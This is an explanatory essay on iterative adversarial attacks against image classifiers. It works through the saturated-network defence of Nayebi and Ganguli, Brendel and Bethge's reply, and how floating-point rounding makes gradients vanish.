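# When iterative attacks fail against saturated networks: what a long unsuccessful search for adversarial examples shows

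## What does an iterative attack do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term after finding that barely perceptible changes to a photograph could make a neural network misclassify it. They produced an adversarial example from every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, an optimiser's changes caused every image to be misclassified, while random noise about sixteen times as large left about half of them correctly classified, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

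Attacks on neural networks are mostly optimisation problems. An iterative attack starts from a correctly classified input, computes which small change would push the classifier towards a mistake, makes that change, and repeats. Reaching a misclassified input demonstrates a weakness in the network, but failing to reach one is harder to interpret. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) reported a run of 30 million iterations that ended without a misclassification. They had trained the network to keep its units on the flat parts of their response curves. The network may have been robust, or the optimiser may have had no usable signal to follow. Telling these apart requires a more detailed account of what an attack computes.

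### Classifiers, losses and budgets

A classifier takes an input x, here a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, z(1) to z(K) for K classes, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Each p(k) lies between 0 and 1, and together they sum to 1. The cross-entropy loss for a label y is then

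L(x, y) = −log p(y)

The cross-entropy loss is close to 0 when the classifier gives the correct label y a probability near 1, about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 at 0.01. Training changes the network's weights to lower this loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. The attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇L, which has one entry per pixel. If the entry is positive, brightening the pixel raises the loss, and if it is negative, darkening the pixel does.

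An attacker who could change the input without limit could always succeed by replacing a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7, so the definition of an adversarial example has to limit the change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines x′ as an adversarial example for x if the classifier mislabels x′ and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε. The limit ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, and the inputs within this distance of x form the epsilon-ball around x.

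Measuring the distance requires a norm, a rule for the size of a change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three usual ones for images: the number of changed pixels (L0), the Euclidean length of the change (L2), and the largest change to any single pixel (L∞, or max norm). Under the max norm, the "ball" is a box, because each pixel can vary within its own range regardless of the others. With a budget of 0.1, a pixel at 0.6 may end up anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. An input's distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change that alters its predicted label. A correctly classified input has an adversarial example exactly when that distance is no larger than the budget.

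An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, so it aims to raise L(x, y) for the true label y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives a particular wrong label t, chosen in advance, so it aims to lower L(x, t). A targeted attack is harder, and its failure rules out less, because an attack that fails to turn a 3 into a 7 leaves eight other wrong digits untried.

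### The update rules

The cheapest gradient attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a non-zero entry moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. This step is based on reasoning about linear models. If a classifier's output is a weighted sum of n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, the largest possible shift in the output under the max norm is ε · m · n, so tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large one. For logistic regression, which applies a squashing function to one such sum, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other change within the budget raises the loss more. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained such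 a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

A targeted attack subtracts the step instead of adding it, because the attacker wants to lower the loss for the target class t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions, with the targeted one as x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t)).

Deep networks are not linear, and a direction that is right at x may be wrong a short way off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many smaller steps of size α and recomputing the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give it for the max norm, the rule is

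xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

where Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the epsilon-ball to the nearest point inside it. For the max norm this just means clipping each pixel to its allowed range. Many versions also start from a random point in the ball. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, for example, add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel before the first step. A new run from another starting point is a restart.

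Nayebi and Ganguli used a plainer rule in their iterative attacks, gradient descent on the input towards a target label:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αₜ · ∇L(xₜ, t)

Plain descent omits PGD's projection, so its update rule doesn't keep the image inside an epsilon-ball. It also omits the sign function, so the length of each step depends on the size of the gradient. If a pixel's gradient entry is a billionth, plain descent moves the pixel by a billionth of α, while PGD moves it by α.

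They ran this rule with Adam, an optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed for training networks. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so that the step size hardly depends on the scale of the gradient. Written out, with g for the current gradient and every operation applied pixel by pixel:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g
v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²
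x ← x − α · m̂ / (√v̂ + 10⁻⁸)

The numbers are the paper's default settings, and the hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. If g stays constant, the ratio is close to +1 or −1 and each pixel moves by about α per step. But the scale of g cancels only while the constant 10⁻⁸ is negligible. With a steady gradient of 10⁻¹², the step shrinks to about a ten-thousandth of α.

L-BFGS, the other optimiser in their experiments, uses an estimate of the loss's curvature to choose the direction of each step, and then tries out step lengths along that direction:

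xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αₜ · Bₜ⁻¹ ∇L(xₜ, t)

Here Bₜ approximates the matrix of second derivatives. Szegedy and his co-authors had already used a version that keeps pixels between 0 and 1. They wanted the smallest change r that produces a chosen label. This is too hard to compute exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss, and searched for the weight that gave the smallest successful change.

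These rules all transform the same gradient, so if it is exactly zero at every pixel from the start, none of them moves the input.

### One PGD step on two pixels

In a simple example, an image has two pixels, u = 0.6 and v = 0.5, and a classifier has two classes with logits z(A) = 4u and z(B) = 2v + 0.95. The true label is A. The logits are 2.40 and 1.95, so the classifier is right, with a probability of 0.61 for A and a loss of 0.49. The attack has a budget of 0.1 in the max norm and a step size of 0.06.

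The gradient of the loss is (−1.56, 0.78), so darkening the first pixel or brightening the second raises the loss. PGD uses only the signs and moves each pixel by 0.06, to (0.54, 0.56). The first pixel may range from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second from 0.4 to 0.6, so the projection leaves them unchanged. The logits are now 2.16 and 2.07. The loss has risen to 0.65, but the label is still A.

The next step leads to (0.48, 0.62), which is outside the box in both coordinates, so the projection returns it to the corner at (0.5, 0.6). There the logits are 2.00 and 2.15, so the label is B and the attack has succeeded. FGSM would have reached that corner in one step.

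Since this classifier is linear, we can also calculate the true distance to the decision boundary with simple arithmetic. Moving both pixels by d in the harmful directions reduces A's lead by 6d. The lead starts at 0.45, so the label flips at a distance of 0.075, and no adversarial example exists within a budget of 0.07. This shortcut doesn't work for a deep network, and Carlini and his co-authors describe computing the exact worst case as usually intractable.

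### Saturation

A unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum h of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. The unit is saturated when h lies so far into a flat range of that function that small changes to the input barely alter the output.

The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−h)), is nearly flat at both ends. At h = 0 its output is 0.5 and its slope is 0.25, but at h = 10 its output is 0.99995 and its slope is about 0.00005. A saturated sigmoid unit therefore has an output near 0 or near 1. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs h when h is positive and 0 otherwise, so it saturates only on the negative side, where its slope is exactly zero. Nayebi and Ganguli define the saturated region as the set of points where the slope is zero. In exact arithmetic, a sigmoid's slope approaches zero but never reaches it, so a sigmoid is never saturated in this strict sense.

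The softmax can saturate too. If one of ten logits leads each of the others by 20, its class has a probability of about 0.99999998, and raising a rival's logit by 1 changes that probability by less than one part in a hundred million. This can make an attack fail even when the hidden units aren't the cause. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained their own saturated networks in reply to Nayebi and Ganguli and found that the softmax was saturated in the ReLU version. In each of these cases, flatness also shrinks the gradient that an attack depends on.

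### Why success and failure are not symmetrical

When an attack returns a misclassified input, anyone can confirm that it is an adversarial example by checking that the change is within the budget and running the classifier once, however crude the optimiser was. A failed attack provides no comparable way to check that no adversarial example exists. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares evaluating a defence to proving a theorem, because the evaluation has to show that no possible adversary can succeed.

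One reason an attack can fail is that the region it searched contains no adversarial example, as in the two-pixel case with a budget of 0.07. Another is that the region contains one but the attack did not reach it. For example, if the budget is 0.1 again and the computed gradient at the original image is exactly zero, PGD started from that image stays at (0.6, 0.5) however many steps it takes, even though the corner at (0.5, 0.6) is still in the box and has the label B.

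The attack may also have found an adversarial example that the code then discarded. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports this bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks. The code returned the last point of the run, even when that point was correctly classified and an earlier one was misclassified.

Sampling more inputs at random does little to rule out rare failures. Carlini and his co-authors give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A gradient attack is much more efficient when it works, but Mądry and his co-authors, whose attack became the standard one, concede that nobody can be certain an attack has found the worst example.

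Robust accuracy, the usual summary figure, is the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) measures it as the percentage of inputs for which the attack found nothing. Suppose a classifier labels 980 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack then breaks 300 of them. Measured robust accuracy is 68%. The 300 images certainly have adversarial examples, but each of the other 680 either has none in the ball or has one that the attack missed. The true figure for those images and that budget can therefore be anything from 0 to 68%, which makes the measured value an upper bound. Measured distances to the boundary are also upper bounds. PGD found its two-pixel example at a distance of 0.1, when the boundary was only 0.075 away.

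Carlini and Wagner state the general rule that attacks give an upper bound on robustness and proofs give a lower bound. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) follows the same rule for defences of language models.

An upper bound on robust accuracy can be very loose. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden networks, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. Croce and Hein later ran a fixed set of four attacks on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 models. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that a score against any fixed attack is relevant only to the extent that the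 attack could be expected to find adversarial examples if they existed.

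## What happened when a saturated network was attacked for 30 million iterations?

Nayebi and Ganguli published their experiment in March 2017. They wanted artificial networks to combine inputs in strongly nonlinear ways, like dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. This goal fits well with the linear account of adversarial examples. If tiny changes to hundreds of pixels fool a network because their effects add up, then units that don't respond to small changes should keep the sum from growing.

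### Training a network into saturation

They added a penalty to the usual training loss. For each unit, the penalty measures the distance d(h) between the unit's input h and the nearest flat part of its activation function. The distances are summed over all units and multiplied by a strength λ:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ · Σ d(h)

For a ReLU, the distance d(h) is 0 when h is negative and equal to h when h is positive. A sigmoid's slope never reaches zero, so its penalty needs a substitute for this distance. The slope itself can work, since it is largest at h = 0 and shrinks on both sides.

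Nayebi and Ganguli increased the penalty gradually during training. A strong penalty from the start would be risky because training, like the attacks, relies on gradients, and a unit that saturates before it has learned anything useful passes almost no gradient back to its weights.

They attacked two fully connected MNIST classifiers, one with sigmoid units and one with ReLUs, and compared each with an ordinary network trained without the penalty. As intended, the penalty pushed the inputs to the units in every layer towards extreme values across all 10,000 test images.

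Under FGSM, the saturated networks were more accurate than both ordinary networks and networks given adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Nayebi and Ganguli described the result as state of the art on MNIST and pointed out that they had trained their own networks without any adversarial examples.

But this score can't distinguish robustness from a failed attack. If the gradients came out as zero, accuracy under attack would equal accuracy on clean images.

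### Evidence that did not come from an attack

Nayebi and Ganguli also looked for signs of robustness inside the networks. They took 100 test images of each digit and measured the distance between the units' outputs for each pair of images. Images of the same digit stayed close together in both kinds of network, but images of different digits were much further apart in the saturated ones, especially in the deeper layers. They argued that an attacker would therefore need to make a larger change to the input. But the distances may be larger simply because saturation pushes outputs to the ends of their range. Two sigmoid outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 have a squared difference of 0.04, while outputs of 0 and 1 have a squared difference of 1. An attacker who flips a saturated unit also changes its output by this larger amount.

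A second result concerned the weights. In the saturated networks the weights had high kurtosis, meaning that most were close to zero and a few were very large. Nayebi and Ganguli tested whether such weights can protect even a linear classifier, which has no flat regions. Their classifier has two prototype vectors, w₁ and w₂, at right angles to each other, and it picks the class whose prototype matches the input better. For an input equal to w₁, the label flips once the max-norm budget exceeds

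ε_min = ‖w₁‖₂² / ‖w₂ − w₁‖₁

The numerator is the correct class's lead. The denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the two prototypes' entries, which is how fast an attacker can reduce that lead by moving every entry at once. Suppose the prototypes have length 1 and 10,000 entries. If every entry is 0.01 or −0.01, the denominator is 100, and changing each input entry by 0.01 flips the label. If each prototype has a single non-zero entry, the denominator is at most 2, and the label flips at 0.5.

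Whether a change is small depends on the size of the input, so they divided this threshold by the average size of the entries in w₁. With random vectors of 20,000 entries, the scaled threshold was almost 40% higher for high-kurtosis weights than for normally distributed ones. It was up to 300% higher for weights drawn from a layer of the saturated network than for weights drawn from the same layer of the ordinary network. The formula gives the exact threshold, so a failed optimiser can't explain this result. But the formula describes a linear classifier with randomly drawn prototypes, and the trained networks had several nonlinear layers.

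### The iterative attacks

For the iterative attacks, Nayebi and Ganguli chose a correctly classified source image and a wrong target label, then used Adam to lower the cross-entropy loss for the target. They started from the image of the source digit on which the network was either least or most confident.

The attack fooled the ordinary network in both cases, usually in fewer than 10 iterations. It failed against the saturated network in several cases, such as the attempt to turn a 3 into a 7. The longest run lasted 30 million iterations and produced no misclassification.

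The image changed at every step, and its mean pixel distance from the starting image grew steadily and then levelled off. So the gradient can't have been exactly zero at every pixel from the start, though it may have been very small, since Adam can change an image even when gradients are tiny. The attack had no distance limit, so it could have ended at even an ordinary picture of a 7.

Nayebi and Ganguli then switched to L-BFGS, with up to 1,000 iterations per attempt. On the ordinary network it always reached the target label, usually within one or two iterations. On the saturated sigmoid network it failed for most combinations of source and target, even when it started from the least confident images. From the most confident images it succeeded in only 5 cases, where ten digits with nine possible targets each would make 90 combinations. They report a similar trend for the ReLU network.

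The few successes show that the saturated network could be fooled and that L-BFGS sometimes had a usable signal. The difference between the two sets of starting images is harder to interpret, because lower confidence could help an attack in two ways. An image on which the network is less confident may lie closer to the decision boundary, which would make it easier to attack even with a perfect optimiser. The units may also be less saturated for such an image, which would give the optimiser a larger gradient. Nayebi and Ganguli favoured a geometric explanation, in which the network's output is flat over long stretches of input space and changes sharply in only a few directions.

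### Brendel and Bethge's reply

Brendel and Bethge answered in April 2017. They trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients that FGSM relied on. Some gradient elements were exactly zero, and the others were extremely small. They concluded that the attacks had failed because of numerical limitations in computing the gradient.

Exact zeros matter most for FGSM, because its sign function scales a tiny gradient element up to a full step but leaves a zero unchanged. Rounding errors can also give a very small element the wrong sign, which moves the pixel in a direction that helps the classifier.

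To fix this, they computed the gradient with a reduced gain. The gain is a factor that multiplies a unit's input, so a lower gain makes the unit's response gentler. A sigmoid unit with input h = 30 has a slope of about 10⁻¹³. With a gain of 0.1, the sigmoid receives 3 instead of 30, and the slope with respect to h is about 0.0045, roughly fifty billion times larger. The attacker uses the gentler response only to choose the direction of the change, then tests the changed image on the original network.

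The resulting estimate can point in a different direction from the true gradient. Suppose a second unit has h = 20. At full gain, its slope is about 22,000 times that of the first unit, so it dominates the gradient. At a gain of 0.1, its slope is only about 2.3 times as large, so both units influence the direction. An attack based on the estimate still succeeds if the original network misclassifies the changed input.

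Reducing the gain works differently in a ReLU network. Multiplying a negative input by 0.1 leaves it negative, so the unit stays off. A lower gain can still help by shrinking the logits, which brings the softmax out of its flat range. If the correct class's lead over each of nine rivals shrinks from 20 to 2, its probability falls from almost 1 to about 0.45, and changes in the logits again affect the loss.

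With the reduced-gain gradient, a single FGSM step cut the sigmoid network's accuracy from 96.6% to 1.7% and the ReLU network's from 98.0% to 8.4%. Adversarial examples therefore existed for nearly all the test images on these replicated networks, but FGSM had not found them using the plain gradient.

### What the reply left untested

Brendel and Bethge worked without the original code, so their networks may have differed from Nayebi and Ganguli's in ways that affect robustness. They also retested only FGSM, not the Adam or L-BFGS attacks, so their figures don't directly explain why the 30-million-iteration run failed.

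The choice of attack matters because the attacks use different losses. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit z(k) is the softmax probability p(k), minus 1 if k is the label used in the loss. FGSM raises the loss for the true label. When that label's probability is near 1, the slope is close to zero for every logit, so FGSM has almost no gradient to follow from the last layer back.

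Nayebi and Ganguli's iterative attacks lowered the loss for a target label instead. When the target's probability is near 0 and the true label's is near 1, the slope of this loss is about −1 for the target's logit and about 1 for the true label's. In exact arithmetic, a targeted attack therefore still has a large gradient at the logits when the softmax is saturated. Saturated hidden units can still shrink that gradient before it reaches the pixels, in both attacks. The sigmoid result is therefore better evidence about the Adam run than the ReLU result is, because Brendel and Bethge had found a saturated softmax in the ReLU case.

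They cautiously concluded that nobody had yet shown that the robustness of highly saturated networks was more than a numerical effect. This puts the burden of proof on the defence's proponents, but it doesn't establish that the original networks had no robustness beyond that effect.

### Later accounts

Nayebi and Ganguli appear not to have published an answer, and nobody appears to have retested their original networks since. Later papers mostly cite the reply as settling the matter. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe the saturated sigmoid network as an example of gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't lead an attack to them. They introduced an attack that needs only the predicted label, which would have suited a retest, but they tried it on networks trained with defensive distillation instead.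 Two of the three also wrote the reply, so their description isn't an independent judgement.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) cites the reply as evidence that numerical saturation interferes with attack-based tests. The paper extends the concern to CLEVER, which samples gradients to estimate how large a change is needed to fool a network. If saturated sigmoids make those gradients round to zero, CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. Goodfellow did not test the 2017 networks either.

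Fontana (2021), in *AND/OR Trade-Off in Artificial Neurons*, goes further and calls the saturation defence broken, again based on the reply. Fontana argues that saturation offers little protection when a unit's weights are large. For example, if a unit's positive weights sum to 100, raising each of their inputs by 0.1 shifts h by 10, enough to move a sigmoid's input from −5 to 5. If the weights sum to 1, the same change shifts h by only 0.1.

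Fontana therefore trained a modified MNIST network with a reward for saturation and rescaled each unit's positive weights to sum to 1. At a budget of 0.3, it kept 71.4% accuracy under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, while a network with standard training fell to 0% under FGSM. Saturation may therefore contribute to robustness when combined with limits on the weights, but several other changes to the network and its training could also explain the results. The measured accuracies are upper bounds, like those of the original defence, and Fontana did not try a reduced-gain gradient.

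Vanishing gradients can also arise without a saturation penalty. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports them in networks trained for many epochs beyond the point of lowest test loss. Inputs far from the decision boundary became increasingly likely to have vanishingly small gradients, many of which the computer returned as exactly zero. The paper attributes this to how closely the network's output had converged in those regions. An attack on an ordinary network trained for too long can therefore run into the same numerical problem.

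## Why do gradients vanish in a saturated network?

An attack gets its gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule one layer at a time, from the loss back to the pixels. A network with two hidden layers computes

h₁ = W₁x + b₁, a₁ = φ(h₁)
h₂ = W₂a₁ + b₂, a₂ = φ(h₂)
z = W₃a₂ + b₃

where φ is the activation function, each W is a matrix of weights and each b is a vector of constants. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is then

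∇L = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ W₃ᵀ g

The vector g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and the diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ hold the slope φ′(h) of each hidden unit. Backpropagation computes this product from right to left. A saturated softmax makes g close to zero, which makes the whole product small. Saturated hidden units make the slopes in D₁ and D₂ close to zero, which makes the product small whatever g is.

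### Slopes in the hidden layers

For a single pixel, the product is a sum over all the paths from that pixel through the hidden units to the logits. Each path contributes its weights, slopes and one entry of g, multiplied together. Along a path through two hidden layers of sigmoid units, the slopes multiply to about 0.06 when both units are at h = 0, and to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when both are at h = 10, which is thirty million times smaller.

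Larger weights don't make up for this. Doubling a unit's weights and its constant moves h from 10 to 20. The weights then contribute twice as much to the product, but the slope shrinks by a factor of about 22,000.

A ReLU's slope is either 1 or 0, so it either passes the gradient back unchanged or blocks it. A ReLU network can have many saturated units and still pass back a usable gradient, as long as enough paths through the network avoid those units.

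### The gradient at the softmax

Written in terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss for a label y is

L = −z(y) + log[exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to z(k) is exp(z(k)) divided by the sum, which is the probability p(k). The first term adds −1 for the label's logit. So g is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a label vector that has a 1 for y and a 0 elsewhere. The entries of g sum to zero.

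Suppose a network has three classes with logits 10, 0 and 0, the true class is A, and a targeted attack aims for B:

| Class | Logit | Probability | Entry of g, untargeted (label A) | Entry of g, targeted (label B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.99991 | −0.00009 | 0.99991 |
| B | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | −0.99995 |
| C | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Both attacks push A's logit down and B's up, the untargeted attack by raising its loss and the targeted attack by lowering its own. But when A leads by 10, the targeted loss's gradient entries for A and B are more than ten thousand times larger than the untargeted loss's. If the lead grows to 30, the untargeted entries shrink to about 10⁻¹³, while the targeted ones stay close to 1 and −1.

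Yu and colleagues rearrange the gradient of each loss so that one factor multiplies the difference between the two highest logits. For an untargeted attack, this factor is 1 − p(max) until the label changes and p(max) afterwards, where p(max) is the highest probability. For a targeted attack, it is p(max) − p(target) before success and 1 − p(max) afterwards. On a confident network, the signal is therefore weakest at the start of an untargeted attack, but only after success in a targeted one. Their experiments covered only untargeted attacks, so the targeted result is supported by the algebra alone.

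The 30-million-iteration run minimised a targeted loss, so a saturated softmax can't explain its failure alone, but saturated hidden units can.

### Rounding loss

FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic a gradient of 10⁻⁴⁰ would work as well as a gradient of 1. The problem comes from storing these numbers with limited precision.

A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits. It can represent values as small as about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ at full precision. Subnormal numbers extend this range down to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, but they have fewer digits the smaller they get. The gaps between neighbouring numbers are wider for larger numbers. The next number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so adding 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1.

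Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, trace what this does to the loss. Standard code subtracts the largest logit from all the others before it takes exponentials, which prevents overflow. If the network is right, the true class then contributes exactly 1 to the softmax's denominator, and all the other classes together contribute exp(−m). The number m is the logit margin, the true class's lead over the others combined:

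m = z(y) − log Σ exp(z(j)), summed over all j other than y

Once m passes about 16.6, exp(−m) is less than half the gap between 1 and the next larger floating-point number, so the denominator rounds to 1. The true class's probability is then exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the true class's entry in g is 1 − 1 = 0. If the top logit in a ten-class network leads each of the others by 20, the margin is about 17.8, which is past this point.

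*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold at about 16 because it compares exp(−m) with the full spacing instead of half of it. Computers normally round to the nearest representable number, so 16.6 is more accurate.

The other classes' entries do not round to zero, because the code computes them without adding them to 1. The untargeted gradient therefore still includes the terms that raise the wrong logits, but it has lost the term that lowers the correct one.

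This can be enough to make an attack fail. Multiplying both logits of the earlier two-pixel classifier by 100 gives z(A) = 400u and z(B) = 200v + 95. The decision boundary doesn't move, but A's lead at the starting point (0.6, 0.5) is now 45. The exact gradient is about (−1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷, 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁸). Its entries have the right signs, so PGD would still reach the adversarial example at (0.5, 0.6) if it used the exact gradient. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, A's entry in g is zero. The first pixel affects only A's logit, so the computed gradient is (0, 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁸). PGD brightens the second pixel to the edge of its range and doesn't change the first. At (0.6, 0.6) the logits are 240 and 215, so the label is still A. A's lead is 25, which is still above 16.6, so further steps change nothing.

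Barron and colleagues repair the lost entry by rewriting it. The standard code computes 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) − 1, which is mathematically equal to

−exp(−m) / (1 + exp(−m))

In this form the numerator is just the small number, and rounding the denominator to 1 barely changes the result. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, standard code returns zero for the loss and for the true class's entry, although the exact entry is about −3 × 10⁻⁸. The rewritten version returns an accurate value. They tested it in training and not in attacks, but the formula for g is the same in both, so the rewritten version would also restore the missing entry in the two-pixel case.

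### Underflow and shorter formats

The wrong classes' entries disappear later, by underflow. If a wrong class's logit is far enough below the top one, its probability is too small for the number format and the computer stores zero. Yu and colleagues put this limit at a gap of about 103 for 32-bit numbers. That figure assumes the computer keeps subnormal numbers. Some hardware and software replace them with zero to save time, which lowers the limit to about 87.

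The thresholds depend heavily on the format:

| Format | Margin beyond which the true class's entry rounds to zero | Gap beyond which a rival's probability underflows |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 5.5 | 92 |
| 16-bit half precision | 7.6 | 16.6 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 103 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 744 |

Barron and colleagues give the rounding thresholds for bfloat16, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, and Yu and colleagues give the underflow limits for half precision, 32-bit and 64-bit. The two remaining values follow from the same formulas. The figure 16.6 appears twice by coincidence, once for rounding loss in 32-bit numbers and once for underflow in half precision.

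The two 16-bit formats fail in different ways. Bfloat16 has almost the same range as a 32-bit number, so it rarely underflows. But it keeps far fewer digits, and it loses the true class's gradient entry to rounding once the other classes together have less than about 0.4% of the probability. Half precision keeps a few more digits but has a much narrower range, so both rounding and underflow cause errors at moderate confidence. Software often runs the network in 16 bits and computes the loss in 32, and then the 32-bit thresholds apply at the softmax.

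Switching to 64 bits helps less than you might expect from the last row. At a margin of 50, 64-bit arithmetic still rounds the true class's entry to zero, so the attack still gets a gradient that lacks the true class's contribution.

Hidden sigmoid units run into the same limits. Software commonly computes their slope as s(1 − s), where s is the unit's output. At an input of h = 20, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds s to 1, so the computed slope is exactly zero. At h = −20, s and the computed slope are both about 2 × 10⁻⁹, although the exact slopes at 20 and −20 are equal. A unit that saturates near 1 therefore blocks the gradient completely at an input of much smaller magnitude than a unit that saturates near 0.

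Even when each slope is large enough for the computer to store, their product can underflow. At h = −30 the slope is about 10⁻¹³. The product of three such slopes is below the smallest number the computer can store at full precision, and the product of four is rounded to zero. Such effects would account for the saturated sigmoid network of Brendel and Bethge, where the gradient was exactly zero at every pixel for 97.9% of the images. A targeted loss can't prevent these effects, because it changes only g.

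### Rounding during training

Liu et al. and Barron et al. found these errors while trying to explain "slingshots", sudden jumps in the training loss long after a network has fitted its training data. In their account, once an example's margin passes the threshold, rounding removes the true class's entry from the gradient, and the remaining gradients are tiny. Adam's running average of squared gradients then shrinks. When some example's margin slips back below the threshold, its entry returns, Adam divides it by a very small number, and the weights take a huge step. Liu et al. measured updates about 40 times larger than usual at a spike in the loss.

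The evidence for this cause is strong, because both teams removed the spikes by changing only the arithmetic. Liu and colleagues computed the loss in 64 bits and left the rest of the network in 32. Barron and colleagues used their rewritten formula. On one of their tasks, arithmetic with remainders, a spike cut a standard network's test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the network with the rewritten loss went on to reach 85%.

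Ordinary training can take a network past the threshold without a saturation penalty. Cross-entropy always falls as the margin grows, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, eventually balances this push. Barron and colleagues calculate that with Adam the balance lies near a margin of log(1/c), where c is the small constant in Adam's denominator. For the usual c = 10⁻⁸, this margin is about 18.4, slightly above the 32-bit threshold. Without weight decay, the margins in their experiments kept rising.

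Liu and colleagues also looked for rounding loss in more typical networks. In an image classifier trained for a million steps, about half of the samples had a loss of exactly zero. In a small language model, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step did, mostly very predictable ones. Barron and colleagues describe the extreme margins in their experiments as uncommon in standard large-scale training. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' results, since a model can be extremely confident about a few easy inputs and much less confident about the rest.

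Rounding can also create a gradient where the exact one is zero. Barron and colleagues trained a network to imitate a copy of itself, so the exact gradient was zero and the weights should not have moved. Standard code returned small non-zero values because it computed the same probabilities in two slightly different ways. Adam then enlarged these values, which in bfloat16 drove the network away from its copy and lowered its accuracy. So the steady changes to the image in the 30-million-iteration run don't prove that Adam had a meaningful gradient, because rounding errors alone could have moved the pixels.

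### Ballot classifiers that saturated by themselves

An election scanner classifies each bubble on a paper ballot as blank or filled. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of classifier for this task, without any defence, to find out whether a dishonest printer could produce bubbles that look empty but count as votes. One training set contained 42,679 images of blank and clearly filled bubbles. A larger set added about 424,000 swatches, which are artificial marks close to the point where a scanner's decision changes. Telling a blank bubble from a filled one is easy, and every neural network reached at least 99.9% accuracy.

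They then ran an untargeted PGD attack with cross-entropy loss for 20 steps on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles and checked whether the largest gradient entry was exactly zero. On the first step, ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network trained on bubbles only, had a zero gradient for all 1,000 images. SimpleCNN, which has three convolutional layers, had a zero gradient for all 500 filled bubbles but none of the blank ones. A linear classifier never had a zero gradient. Adding swatches to the training data barely helped SimpleCNN, which still had a zero gradient for 498 filled bubbles, but it reduced ResNet-20's count to 23 filled and 156 blank bubbles.

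SimpleCNN's blank bubbles show that rounding loss alone doesn't produce a zero gradient. The network trained only on bubbles gave the wrong class an average probability of about 10⁻²¹ on these images. At such confidence, the true class's entry in the gradient must typically have rounded to zero, but the wrong class's entry was still nonzero. The whole gradient vanishes at the softmax only if that entry is also zero.

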